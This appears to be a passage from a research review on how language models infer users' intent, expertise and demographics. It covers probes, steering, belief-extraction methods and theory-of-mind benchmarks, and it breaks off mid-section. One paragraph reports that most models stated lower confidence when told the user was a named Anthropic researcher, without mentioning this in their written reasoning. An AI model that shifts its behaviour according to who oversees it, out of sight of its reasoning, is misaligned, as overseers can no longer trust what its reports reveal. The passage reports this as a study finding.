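On the Gem Set, 17 of the 20 models tested scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing, largely because of how Yin and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that all 11 downloadable models had failed on a first run, and those 11 are among the 17. Llama 70B scored zero with the answer options in their original order and between 5% and 6% when they were reordered. The scores of the other nine models are more informative because those models played no part in the selection. Still, questions that all 11 models failed are probably more likely than others to have doubtful answer keys.

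The human score of 81.1% on the full test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody took the test. Yin and colleagues estimated it mainly from how often the original datasets' labellers agreed with one another. They found no usable figure for 29 of the 49 datasets, and counted one dataset labelled by a single expert as 100%. Models probably do worse than people on these questions, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

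After fine-tuning, the small model Qwen3-4B outscored all the leading models, but much of what it learned seems to be how each dataset's labellers used their categories, because its gains carried over only modestly to new areas. Yin and colleagues repeated the training with one area left out each time, then tested the model on that area. Averaged over the 12 areas of the full test, the model gained about 26 points when its training included the area and about 6 when it didn't. For empathetic replies, the area closest to personal conversation, it gained 50 points with the area included and 1 point without it. Picking the right purpose from a set of options also doesn't show that a model would act on that purpose when writing a reply.

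### When wording is evidence about the asker

Wording can reveal something about the person asking, but the consistency condition treats differences in wording as noise. A doctor and a frightened patient may both ask whether two drugs are safe together, and their vocabulary may be the only clue to which of them is asking. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) argues that novices need short answers without jargon, while experts want dense ones that start with the conclusion. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates expertise from the question's text and the user's typing patterns, then adapts its explanation. A model that gave the doctor and the patient the same reply would meet the consistency condition, but at least one of them would get a poor answer.

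Kunievsky and Evans reply that phrasing is a "confounded signal". In training text, style goes together with mood, personality and social habits as well as purpose, so a model can learn to react to one of those instead of purpose. They also warn that sensitivity to wording could be unfair, because it often tracks dialect or education. In a smaller experiment on loan decisions, some rewordings of the instructions systematically shifted Llama 70B's verdicts on the same applicant. Their case for consistency is convincing here, since nobody should be denied a loan because of phrasing.

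It is less convincing for explanations, though their relaxed definition could allow a model to adapt to the patient and still pass. An evaluator could count "explain this to a beginner" as a separate purpose, or score only the medical advice and ignore its style. But someone has to decide in advance which differences should matter, because that decision can't be derived from the mathematics.

Wording can also mislead a model about a user's expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes an exam-taking study in which novices sent an AI assistant longer questions with more jargon than experts did, because they stayed close to the wording of the exam. A system that judged expertise by vocabulary would have given the novices the terse, technical answers they were least able to use.

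When people ask about themselves, their wording may contain reasoning that the reply should address. "Why do I keep putting off this application?" and "Why am I too lazy to finish this application?" both ask for an explanation of the same delay, and a lenient judge might accept them as paraphrases. But the second assumes that laziness is the cause, and a model that ignored this difference would miss the claim that most needed checking.

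### Consistent answers for nobody in particular

A system with one stock answer per topic could get a perfect score on the variance test. If it gave one fixed answer to every question about delay and another to every question about quitting a job, purpose would explain all the variation and the index would be 1. The sensitivity condition rules out giving everyone the same answer, but it allows a fixed answer for each topic.

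Kunievsky and Evans accept that their test measures consistency, not correctness. In their example, a model trained only on economic data from 2020 could give the same outdated answer to every version of a question about 2023. They offer the test as a complement to accuracy scores and show how to apply the same calculation to whether answers are correct. In principle, an evaluator could also score how well each answer fits the person who asked, but would need to know something about that person.

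The definition is also limited because $\tau$ assigns exactly one purpose to each prompt. The pharmacist and the graphic designer sent the same eight words for different reasons. A model that sees only those words must treat the two askers alike, which is a success under the definition. Kunievsky and Evans define a prompt as the full text the model receives, so earlier messages could distinguish the askers, but their experiment used isolated questions.

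In both tests, researchers supplied the purposes. GPT-4.1 generated the nouns for the estimation questions, and IntentGrasp's answer key mostly records what annotators thought a message was for. Some of its source datasets contain messages from real customers, but the test doesn't check its answers with those customers, which studies of users' own reported thoughts try to do. A fixed answer key is also only reliable if the purpose doesn't change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) points out that people rarely state everything they want at the start and revise it during the conversation.

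## Do models hold an internal picture of the person asking?

Researchers often can't tell from replies alone whether a model is using a picture of the asker or only reacting to particular words, so some look for the picture inside the model. Anyone with access can read the written notes that some chatbot services keep about their users, but what a model infers during a conversation exists only as numbers that researchers have to decode.

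### Probes and steering, step by step

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, for every token. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers often study the activation at the last token because it can contain information from the whole conversation.

To train a probe for education, researchers collect conversations labelled "school" or "university", run each one through the model and save an activation from one layer. They then fit a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation, and test it on conversations it wasn't fitted to. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the usual form of such a classifier as $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the activation and $W$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and offset.

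Suppose an activation had only two numbers, $h = (2, -1)$, and the fitted weights were $(0.8, 0.5)$ with an offset of $-0.3$. The score would be $0.8 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) - 0.3 = 0.8$, which the standard logistic formula converts into a 69% probability of "university".

Steering changes the activation while the model is running. A common method takes the average activation for each label and adds the difference between them:

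$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{school}} - \mu_{\text{university}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the difference were $(-1, -0.5)$ and $\alpha$ were 1, the activation would become $(1, -1.5)$ and the probe's probability of "university" would fall to 44%. That drop is just arithmetic. The real test is what the model writes next, for instance whether it starts explaining a mortgage in simpler terms. Researchers also try random directions of the same length, since any large enough push can disturb a reply.

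### Age, gender, education and class in Llama 2

In the best-known early study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues reported that Llama-2-Chat, a prominent open model, has a "user model". They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced a few thousand conversations for each attribute. They then trained two kinds of probe on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat. Reading probes, applied after a prompt asking the model about the user, were 94% to 98% accurate. Control probes, applied at the end of the user's own message and used for steering, were 91% to 96% accurate.

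The researchers also built a dashboard that showed these readings beside the chat. When 19 real people used it, the readings were 78% accurate after six turns, and less accurate for women than for men.

If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that they are wealthy. In a talk, Viegas (2024), a co-author of the study, asked whether the probe had captured an attribute of the user or "merely the attributes of their words". Chen and colleagues answered that the probes became more accurate at deeper layers, which suggests that the model computes something beyond the words it starts with. But accuracy should rise with depth even if later layers only add a tally of telling words from the conversation, because at the earliest layers the activation at the last token reflects little except that token.

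### How much the text gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this worry directly. He argues that a probe's score means little until you know two other numbers. The *floor* is how well somebody could predict the property from simple inputs, such as counts of words and letter sequences, without the model. The *ceiling* is how well anyone could predict it from everything the model received. For a numerical property $T$, simple inputs $O$ and full inputs $I$, he defines them as the best achievable shares of explained variance:

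$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The gap between them is the *headroom*, the range in which a probe can show that the model has worked out something that the simple inputs don't already give away. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

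$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A probe can still score well under Garg's method. Other researchers had trained probes to predict the location of a named place from Llama 2's activations. For places around the world, predicting from the spelling of the name alone scores 0.61, which is the floor. With the ceiling set to 1, the headroom is 0.39. The probe on the largest model scored 0.91, recovering $0.30/0.39$, or 77%, of the headroom. For places in New York City, whose names often contain a borough or a number, the floor was 0.33 and the same model's probe scored 0.36, recovering only 4% of the headroom.

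It gives much less support to the probes for user attributes. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of Chen and colleagues' released conversations, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Guessing the commonest label | Wording alone (floor) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
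| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. Because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, a difference of a point or two in accuracy changes $U$ greatly, so Garg compares the raw scores instead.

The classifier did just as well (0.91 to 0.98) when given only the user's side of each conversation, so the cues are in what the pretend users wrote. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues reflected the style of the model playing the user rather than the attribute.

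These accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama 2 had a user model. Garg adds that they can't show it lacked one either. Everything a model infers about a stranger has to start from the text, so a model with an excellent picture of its users would also score about 0.97 on these conversations. A fair test needs conversations in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away. The floor applies only to reading, so it doesn't affect any evidence from steering.

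### Whether models use what a probe can read

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its reply. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B that varied the name at the end of a message and whether the phrasing was more typical of men or of women. Probes could decode both the gender of the name and the style of writing, but only the style affected the model's replies.

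In Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, the researchers compared matched conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or of playground games. No user stated their race, gender or age. Each conversation ended by asking for five films. For 50 pairs of conversations in each of nine conditions, Yan and colleagues measured how far the cues had moved the activation,

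$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{cued}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{query alone}} \rVert},$$

and how far they had moved the recommendations. In the five models they tested, cues associated with Black users and with children always shifted the films, and cues associated with white users never did. Where behaviour shifted strongly, the internal movement usually tracked it, with correlations of up to 0.87.

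This correlation isn't surprising, because models compute their replies from their activations. Stronger evidence came from removing the direction associated with a cue while the model wrote its answer, which often suppressed the shift. This worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased the stereotyping. But removing one cue's influence without disturbing another's worked only for some models and attributes.

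These models use the conversation to guess what group the asker belongs to, and that guess affects their answers. A user who mentions playground games may be a child, a parent or a teacher, so an answer that shifts towards children's films suits only some of them.

Models also react to particular individuals if they are well known. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, told models who the user was and then gave them tasks in which that shouldn't matter. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 stated 5 percentage points less confidence in its predictions of its own behaviour than it did with ordinary users. Of 24 models compared, 22 gave lower confidence for her than for people with ordinary names, although not all of these differences were statistically reliable. The newest Claude and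 GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, so reading it would not reveal the effect. This comes closer to a picture of one person than a demographic guess does, but it depends on the person having been written about in the training data, which presumably rules out the pharmacist with the unfinished application.

### What a model assumes and what is true

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on labels describing the user. But if a model wrongly treats a woman as a man, a probe that correctly outputs "woman" misses the assumption shaping the reply. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, therefore look for the model's *revealed belief*, which means only an assumption about the user that affects its answers to later questions. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the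 model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated them as living in Japan.

Choi and colleagues trained a second model, a decoder, to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1. They then applied it to real conversations whose participants had stated their gender in a survey. To identify the model's belief about the user's gender, they used two follow-up requests, one for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user and one for an obituary. They could use only the conversations in which both requests revealed the same belief. The decoder's answer matched that belief 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Asking the model to guess the user's gender gave the right answer 56% of the time. For the larger Llama model, and for attributes other than gender, every follow-up request they tried was heavily biased towards one answer.

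A decoder that read from a single middle layer was about as good at reading beliefs as one that used all layers, but only the all-layer version could reliably steer the model. When the researchers edited the activations until the single-layer decoder reported a different gender, the model's behaviour hardly changed. Accurate decoding therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers have found what the model acts on.

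### Belief Self-Distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find an internal picture of the person asking that researchers can both read and edit. Its method uses two identical copies of a model, a teacher and a student, without changing the weights of either.

First, they give the model a conversation followed by multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent is "good-faith" or "abusive". They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities. The result, $b_a(c)$, is the model's belief about attribute $a$ after conversation $c$.

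Next, the teacher processes the conversation alone. A trained matrix $A$ compresses its last activation, $h_T$, into a *user vector* of 128 numbers. In Llama's case that is one thirty-second of the original size. The student receives only the multiple-choice question, without the conversation, and a second trained matrix, $B$, adds the user vector to its activation:

$$v_{\text{user}} = A\,h_T, \qquad \tilde{h}_S = h_S + B\,v_{\text{user}}.$$

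Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to bring the student's answers, $\hat{b}_a(c)$, as close as possible to the original ones. The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathcal{L} = E_{c,a}\big[D_{KL}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat{b}_a(c)\big)\big].$$

If the original belief was 70% "university" and 30% "school" and the student answers 50–50, the divergence is 0.08, and it falls to zero when the two match. The student never receives the conversation, so anything it gets right about a particular user must come from those 128 numbers.

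Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices on about 50,000 texts, a mixture of real chats and prompts written to get around safety rules. They used three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, and covered 13 user attributes. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, politics and income. The other eight include emotional state, trust in AI, preferred kind of evidence and whether the user is seeking truth or confirmation.

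Probes on the user vector recovered the models' beliefs nearly as well as probes on the full activation. For Llama, the user vector scored 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full activation and 0.32 for random vectors, on a measure that weights rare and common answers equally. Editing made a bigger difference. The researchers chose a target, such as "female" for a user the model had taken to be male, and counted how often editing flipped the model's multiple-choice answers.

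| Model | Steering through the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The new method's advantage is largest for Llama and smaller for the other two models. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because training had fitted $B$ to shift answers to these same questions, while ordinary steering had not been fitted to them. For open-ended writing, Holmov and colleagues give examples but no success rate. In one, changing the inferred income from middle to low made the model's travel suggestions cheaper.

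When the researchers steered one user attribute in Llama, its answers about the other twelve also flipped 37% of the time on average. This may be partly because the model doesn't represent the attributes separately. The directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors, style of interaction and benign intent nearly coincide, which looks more like one broad judgment of the user than four separate ones. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's refusals change with the intent it infers.

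Holmov and colleagues then checked whether researchers could have found the same thing more easily by training probes on prompts that state an attribute outright. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) had used planted cues and probes to study stereotypes, partly because earlier work had found that asking models whether they personalize their answers doesn't reveal that they do. For their version of this approach, Holmov and colleagues put sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of ordinary requests. Probes trained on these examples scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar ones but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7 on them.

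The drop is a serious warning about planted cues, and it fits Garg's warning, since a classifier that only spotted the phrase "much money" would also do well on the planted examples. But some of the drop may come from a difference in labels. In the planted examples the correct label is what the user declared, while in the natural ones it is what the model answered, so the probes had a different target as well as different text. Holmov and colleagues also compared their probes with random vectors, not with a classifier that reads the conversation. Garg's question therefore remains open for their probe results, though not for their steering results.

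### Thirteen categories and one train of thought

This method does not check whether the model's beliefs about the user are true. Llama took the user to be university-educated in 94% of the conversations, but neither the training nor the scoring used any record of the users' real schooling. Holmov and colleagues say that the beliefs may be inaccurate or stereotyped. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, steering a model towards the user's correct age group made its reports about the user more accurate, and steering it away made them less accurate, but this required knowing the user's age beforehand.

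Only about 20% of the user vector differs from one user to another. The rest describes a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, calm and well-meaning, though the models' confidence is high only for "well-meaning". The three models' user vectors vary around this default in similar ways, and the researchers could transfer a belief from one model to another in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% by chance. Models trained on similar text could easily share mistakes too.

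Even a perfectly accurate vector would leave out most of what matters in a question like the pharmacist's. The 13 attributes allow about 2.8 million combinations. One might correctly describe her as a stressed, university-educated woman who wants the truth, but none includes her thought that putting off a form makes her lazy. The attribute closest to reasoning only grades it as simple, moderate or sophisticated, so two people with identical vectors could be making opposite mistakes about themselves.

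A method without a fixed list might get closer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Claude model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, rewarding descriptions that allowed a better reconstruction. They found that the descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it.

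The descriptions also revealed an unfounded assumption. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, even before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers eventually found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

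The descriptions are in ordinary sentences, so one could in principle include the detail that a user blames her delay on laziness. But they often contain invented details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting recurring themes over specific claims. A theme such as "self-criticism" would fit many other people who write to a chatbot about a missed deadline.

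## Do models act on the intent they have inferred?

Suppose a person tells a chatbot about a birdhouse they have just built and gets five suggestions for improving it. The model may have failed to infer that the person wanted congratulations, or its activations may have contained that information without affecting the reply. Both failures produce the same reply, so distinguishing them requires both a probe of the activations and a record of behaviour. Kwon, an independent researcher, used both in *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026).

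### One birdhouse, two reasons for showing it

Kwon wrote 120 short messages in which someone shares an object, two for each of 60 objects. The two messages in a pair have different openings but the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share what they make, which suggests a wish for recognition. In the other, the sender asks the model to be blunt about the flaws.

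A probe then read the model's activation just before the reply began. Because the two endings are identical, any difference must come from what the model carried forward from the opening. Kwon used eight phrasings of each wish, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. Tested the same way, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, about chance. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24.

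This answers much of Garg's objection to the earlier probes for age and gender, where the wording alone revealed the answer. But word counting is easy to beat. "Be blunt" and "don't hold back" share no words, and a model could recognize them as paraphrases without representing anything about the sender. The senders also more or less say what they want in these messages, so the perfect score may show only that the model understood a sentence.

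In the harder version, the sender doesn't say what they want. The birdhouse is either a birthday present for their mother or a piece for their portfolio, and the model has to infer that the first sender probably wants appreciation and the second scrutiny. Probes on six models scored between 0.87 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 for word counts. Because birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, the probes might have been detecting warmth instead of intent, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Models seem to infer unstated intent, but less reliably than the perfect scores on stated intent suggest.

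### What the models wrote back

Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the object without offering feedback. Qwen2.5-3B did so 65% of the time. Otherwise it wrote things like "I'd love to read your short story and provide feedback". Because the count relied on a list of phrases, Kwon and two others checked 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. The two independent raters agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). By majority vote of all three, the model honoured the wish 71% of the time by default and 100% under steering.

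| Model | Honours a wish for recognition by default | When steered towards recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe scored 1.00 on all six models, but only the top three show a clear gap between what the probe could detect and what the model did. Qwen2.5-32B, which Kwon probed but did not steer, followed the wish 78% of the time. Most of the larger models lack this gap, but size doesn't explain it well, because Phi-3.5-mini did best with fewer than 4 billion weights. The models may just differ in how readily they offer feedback to anyone.

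These replies were at most 40 tokens long, or roughly 30 words, so a model that congratulated the sender and didn't give tips until the fourth sentence would pass. Steering also became less effective as replies got longer. In a test on 24 messages, the steered Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback in 3 replies when limited to 45 tokens and in 17 when allowed 100.

Besides steering, an instruction that spelled out what the sender wanted also helped, raising Qwen2.5-3B's score to 93%. A vaguer instruction, to consider what the person was looking for, lowered the score from 65% to 45%, apparently because it encouraged the model to be helpful.

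### Did steering make the model act on the intent?

Kwon's attempt to steer with the usual difference of averages failed at layer 24, even though the probe was perfect there. Steering worked when Kwon used the probe's own weights as the direction and applied them at layer 30. In further tests, steering at layer 24 left honouring at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Kwon reads this as a delay between representing the intent and using it, but concedes that information a model does act on might show the same pattern.

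There is a bigger problem. When Kwon applied the same steering to senders who had asked for criticism, the two smaller Qwen models went from giving feedback 77% and 80% of the time to 7% and 12%. In Llama the rate fell from 68% to 42%. A better measure of whether a model acts on intent is therefore the difference between the two groups of senders:

$$\Delta = P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{wants criticism}) - P(\text{feedback} \mid \text{wants recognition}).$$

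In Kwon's figures, $\Delta$ without steering was about 0.4 for the two Qwen models and 0.25 for Llama, so these models already acted on the sender's intent to a considerable extent. With steering, $\Delta$ fell to 0.1 or less for the Qwen models and barely changed for Llama (0.27). Steering made the Qwen models treat nearly every sender as wanting recognition, instead of responding to what each one wanted.

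Kwon argues that the direction does more than turn feedback on or off, because it is almost at right angles to one fitted to the replies alone (cosines of 0.09 to 0.13). None of 48 random directions of the same strength matched its effect on either Qwen model, but the best produced separations of 13 and 15 replies, compared with 14 and 16 for the original direction. Even so, a sender who had asked for the flaws would have found it hard to tell the direction's effect from simply turning feedback on or off.

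Other contrasts gave mixed results. When people wanted either to vent or to solve a problem, the original pattern recurred in Qwen2.5-3B (70% by default, 98% steered), but Llama already honoured the wish to vent 88% of the time. When people wanted either support or practical help but did not say which, probes scored 0.71 to 0.86, against 0.57 for word counts, but steering worked no better than random directions. Kwon's preregistered test of why only some models show the gap was inconclusive. The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from one two-way contrast, tested in small open models on messages that one person wrote.

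### Mouldy crisps

Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs and goals *theory of mind*. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish a language model's *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what someone thinks, from its *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting to it. They argue that most tests measure the literal ability, although people usually care about the functional one.

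*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether models can infer what a person knows and use it to predict and judge what that person does. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

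| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

A score of 15% is too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o seems to have judged Mary using information about the mould that she didn't have. Asking it to reason step by step helped only a little. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that her neighbour would keep a safe distance because the neighbour might know or suspect the snake was there.

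Including the model's own answer about Mary's awareness in the prompt worked better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting what she would do rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score on judging whether that was reasonable rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o reached 82.8% and 42.2%. But with this reminder, the model no longer has to work out for itself which fact matters.

The high scores in the first column also call for caution. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8%, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. The smaller model's score looks more like a bias toward "no" than an understanding of what shoppers know. A fairer test would include stories in which Mary has looked inside the can.

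### Newer tests of stating and using

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses harder material, drawn from real counselling and persuasion conversations. Given a conversation, GPT-5 picked the right description of a speaker's mental state 93% to 95% of the time. Given only a description of the speaker's mental state, it picked the right continuation from four options 15% to 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The task is possible, since Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80% and 87% on it and a professional counsellor got all 20 of the sample items right.

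GPT-5 scored low partly because the wrong options closely resembled the right one. When unrelated options replaced them, it scored 62% to 95%. On the easier half of the test, describing mental states, ordinary people scored only 24% to 32%, close to chance, while most models exceeded 80%. GPT-4o wrote the answer options. Professional checkers reviewed them, but models may still be better at recognizing how another model describes a state of mind.

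In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models control agents in a simulated house, where each agent has private information and can send a limited number of messages. In a typical failure, an agent knows which cabinet to use but tells its partner only after the partner has put the object in the wrong one. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, answered 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly but completed only 3% to 8% of the hard tasks on single attempts. On a stricter measure, none completed any hard task in all three attempts.

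However, Gemini-Pro completed 39% of the standard tasks but answered only 28% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. Juneja and colleagues had generated the hard tasks from a pool with a higher share of earlier failures. Models are therefore not always worse at acting on what others know than at stating it, and the size of any gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

The latest models also make mistakes when they only have to state what someone believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on chains of belief, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Each link depended on a separate event in the story, because older tests often allowed shortcuts. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.0% with one link to 32.5% with four, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. People who couldn't reread the stories averaged 33.3% across all lengths.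 A chatbot rarely needs to follow four links to understand the person asking, but it does need to follow one, and Opus 5.5 got nearly a third of one-link questions wrong when asked to answer directly.

The characters in these tests are shoppers, clients and housemates, not the person typing. In Kwon's study, the mental state belongs to the person sending the message, but the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. There is little direct evidence on whether the newest models act on what they infer about the asker's intent.

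### Is an unused signal understanding?

Kwon concludes that a model that misses the point of a message usually "gets it" but doesn't act on it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, give two explanations for such a gap. The model may have the relevant knowledge but apply it inconsistently, or it may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction. On the *SimpleToM* stories, Llama 3.1 8B identified 99.4% of mental states but predicted only 28.9% of actions. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%, which favours the first explanation.

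The same researchers also tested models on how people's mental states change over time. Even with a table of the correct states, Llama scored only 22.0% overall and Qwen2.5-7B 42.2%. Saxena and colleagues caution that improving with help doesn't prove that a model had the knowledge all along, nor does failing with help prove that it is incapable.

Several researchers would object to calling readable information "understanding". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes what a probe can read from what a model uses, and either can occur without the other. In a study of image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count from late activations that no longer affected the answer, but could read little from earlier activations that did. A probe may also have found something that merely accompanies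 the property of interest, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. With Kwon's unstated wishes, the probe might be detecting whether an occasion is family or professional.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a stricter test, which removes the information and checks whether behaviour changes. In work of this kind, how well a probe reads a property has not always matched how much the property matters to the model's task. Adding a strong push along a direction, as Kwon did, shows that the direction can change replies, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

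Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) examined the car wash question in a similar way in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They trained probes to detect whether a hidden requirement, such as needing the car, applied to a puzzle. The probes were 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then stated the requirement outright, saved the resulting activation and copied it into a run where the requirement was unstated. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 ($e^{6.4}$) in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

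Li, Krishnan and Padman describe GPT-OSS-20B as knowing the requirement without using it. But the puzzles with and without the requirement differ in wording, and the probe may have partly detected that difference. Copying one activation at one layer can also miss information elsewhere in the model. Their prompting results are easier to interpret. Prompts that asked ten models to list preconditions or think through the goal raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points on average when the requirement applied, and lowered it by about 40 points or more when it didn't. Like Kwon's steering, the prompts made models apply a consideration more often without making them better at telling when it was relevant.

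A model can act more consistently with its beliefs without representing its situation more clearly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a maze described in text. In three of the failures examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. After it reasoned in writing, its moves matched its decoded beliefs more closely, even though probes could read its location less precisely than before.

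*Use and usability* (2026) calls information *usable* if its format allows later processing to draw on it, whether or not anything does. The sender's wish seems to be usable in Kwon's models, and they partly use it, much as the need for a car influenced answers to the car wash question, but often too little. Saying that the model understands but fails to act claims too much, and saying that it doesn't understand ignores the effect that intent already has on its replies. A developer could strengthen that effect by steering the model only when a probe detects a wish for recognition. The probe and the steering rule would then connect the wish to the reply, which the model had failed to do reliably.

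Any such system would also depend on the label being right. Kwon decided that a person with a birdhouse for their mother wants appreciation, but there was no real sender to confirm this. Someone about to give that birdhouse as a gift might also want to know whether the roof will leak.

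## Can models tell what a person was thinking during a conversation?

People who have just used a chatbot can say what they were thinking, and researchers can compare a model's guesses with those accounts. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such accounts from 1,058 people they recruited online. The participants held 2,155 conversations with 20 language models and wrote 10,174 private notes about why they had sent a message or how they took a reply.

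### Notes written beside the chat

Each participant picked two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes to work on each with a chatbot. They didn't know which model they were using. They could click a button under each of their own messages to note their reasons, and one under each reply to note their reactions. The chatbot never received these notes. About three-quarters of the notes were between 4 and 20 tokens long, roughly the length of the messages they explained.

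One participant asked what to do in Paris and got a five-day itinerary of roughly 1,500 words. In a note, the participant called it "almost overwhelming" and wished the chatbot had narrowed the options down. In the next message, the participant asked for the top three things to do.

In that case the complaint reached the chatbot, but many others did not. The researchers found 1,000 usable complaints in the notes and only 450 in the follow-up messages from the same conversations. Most reactions weren't complaints, and 72% expressed plain approval.

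### Guessing what the notes would say

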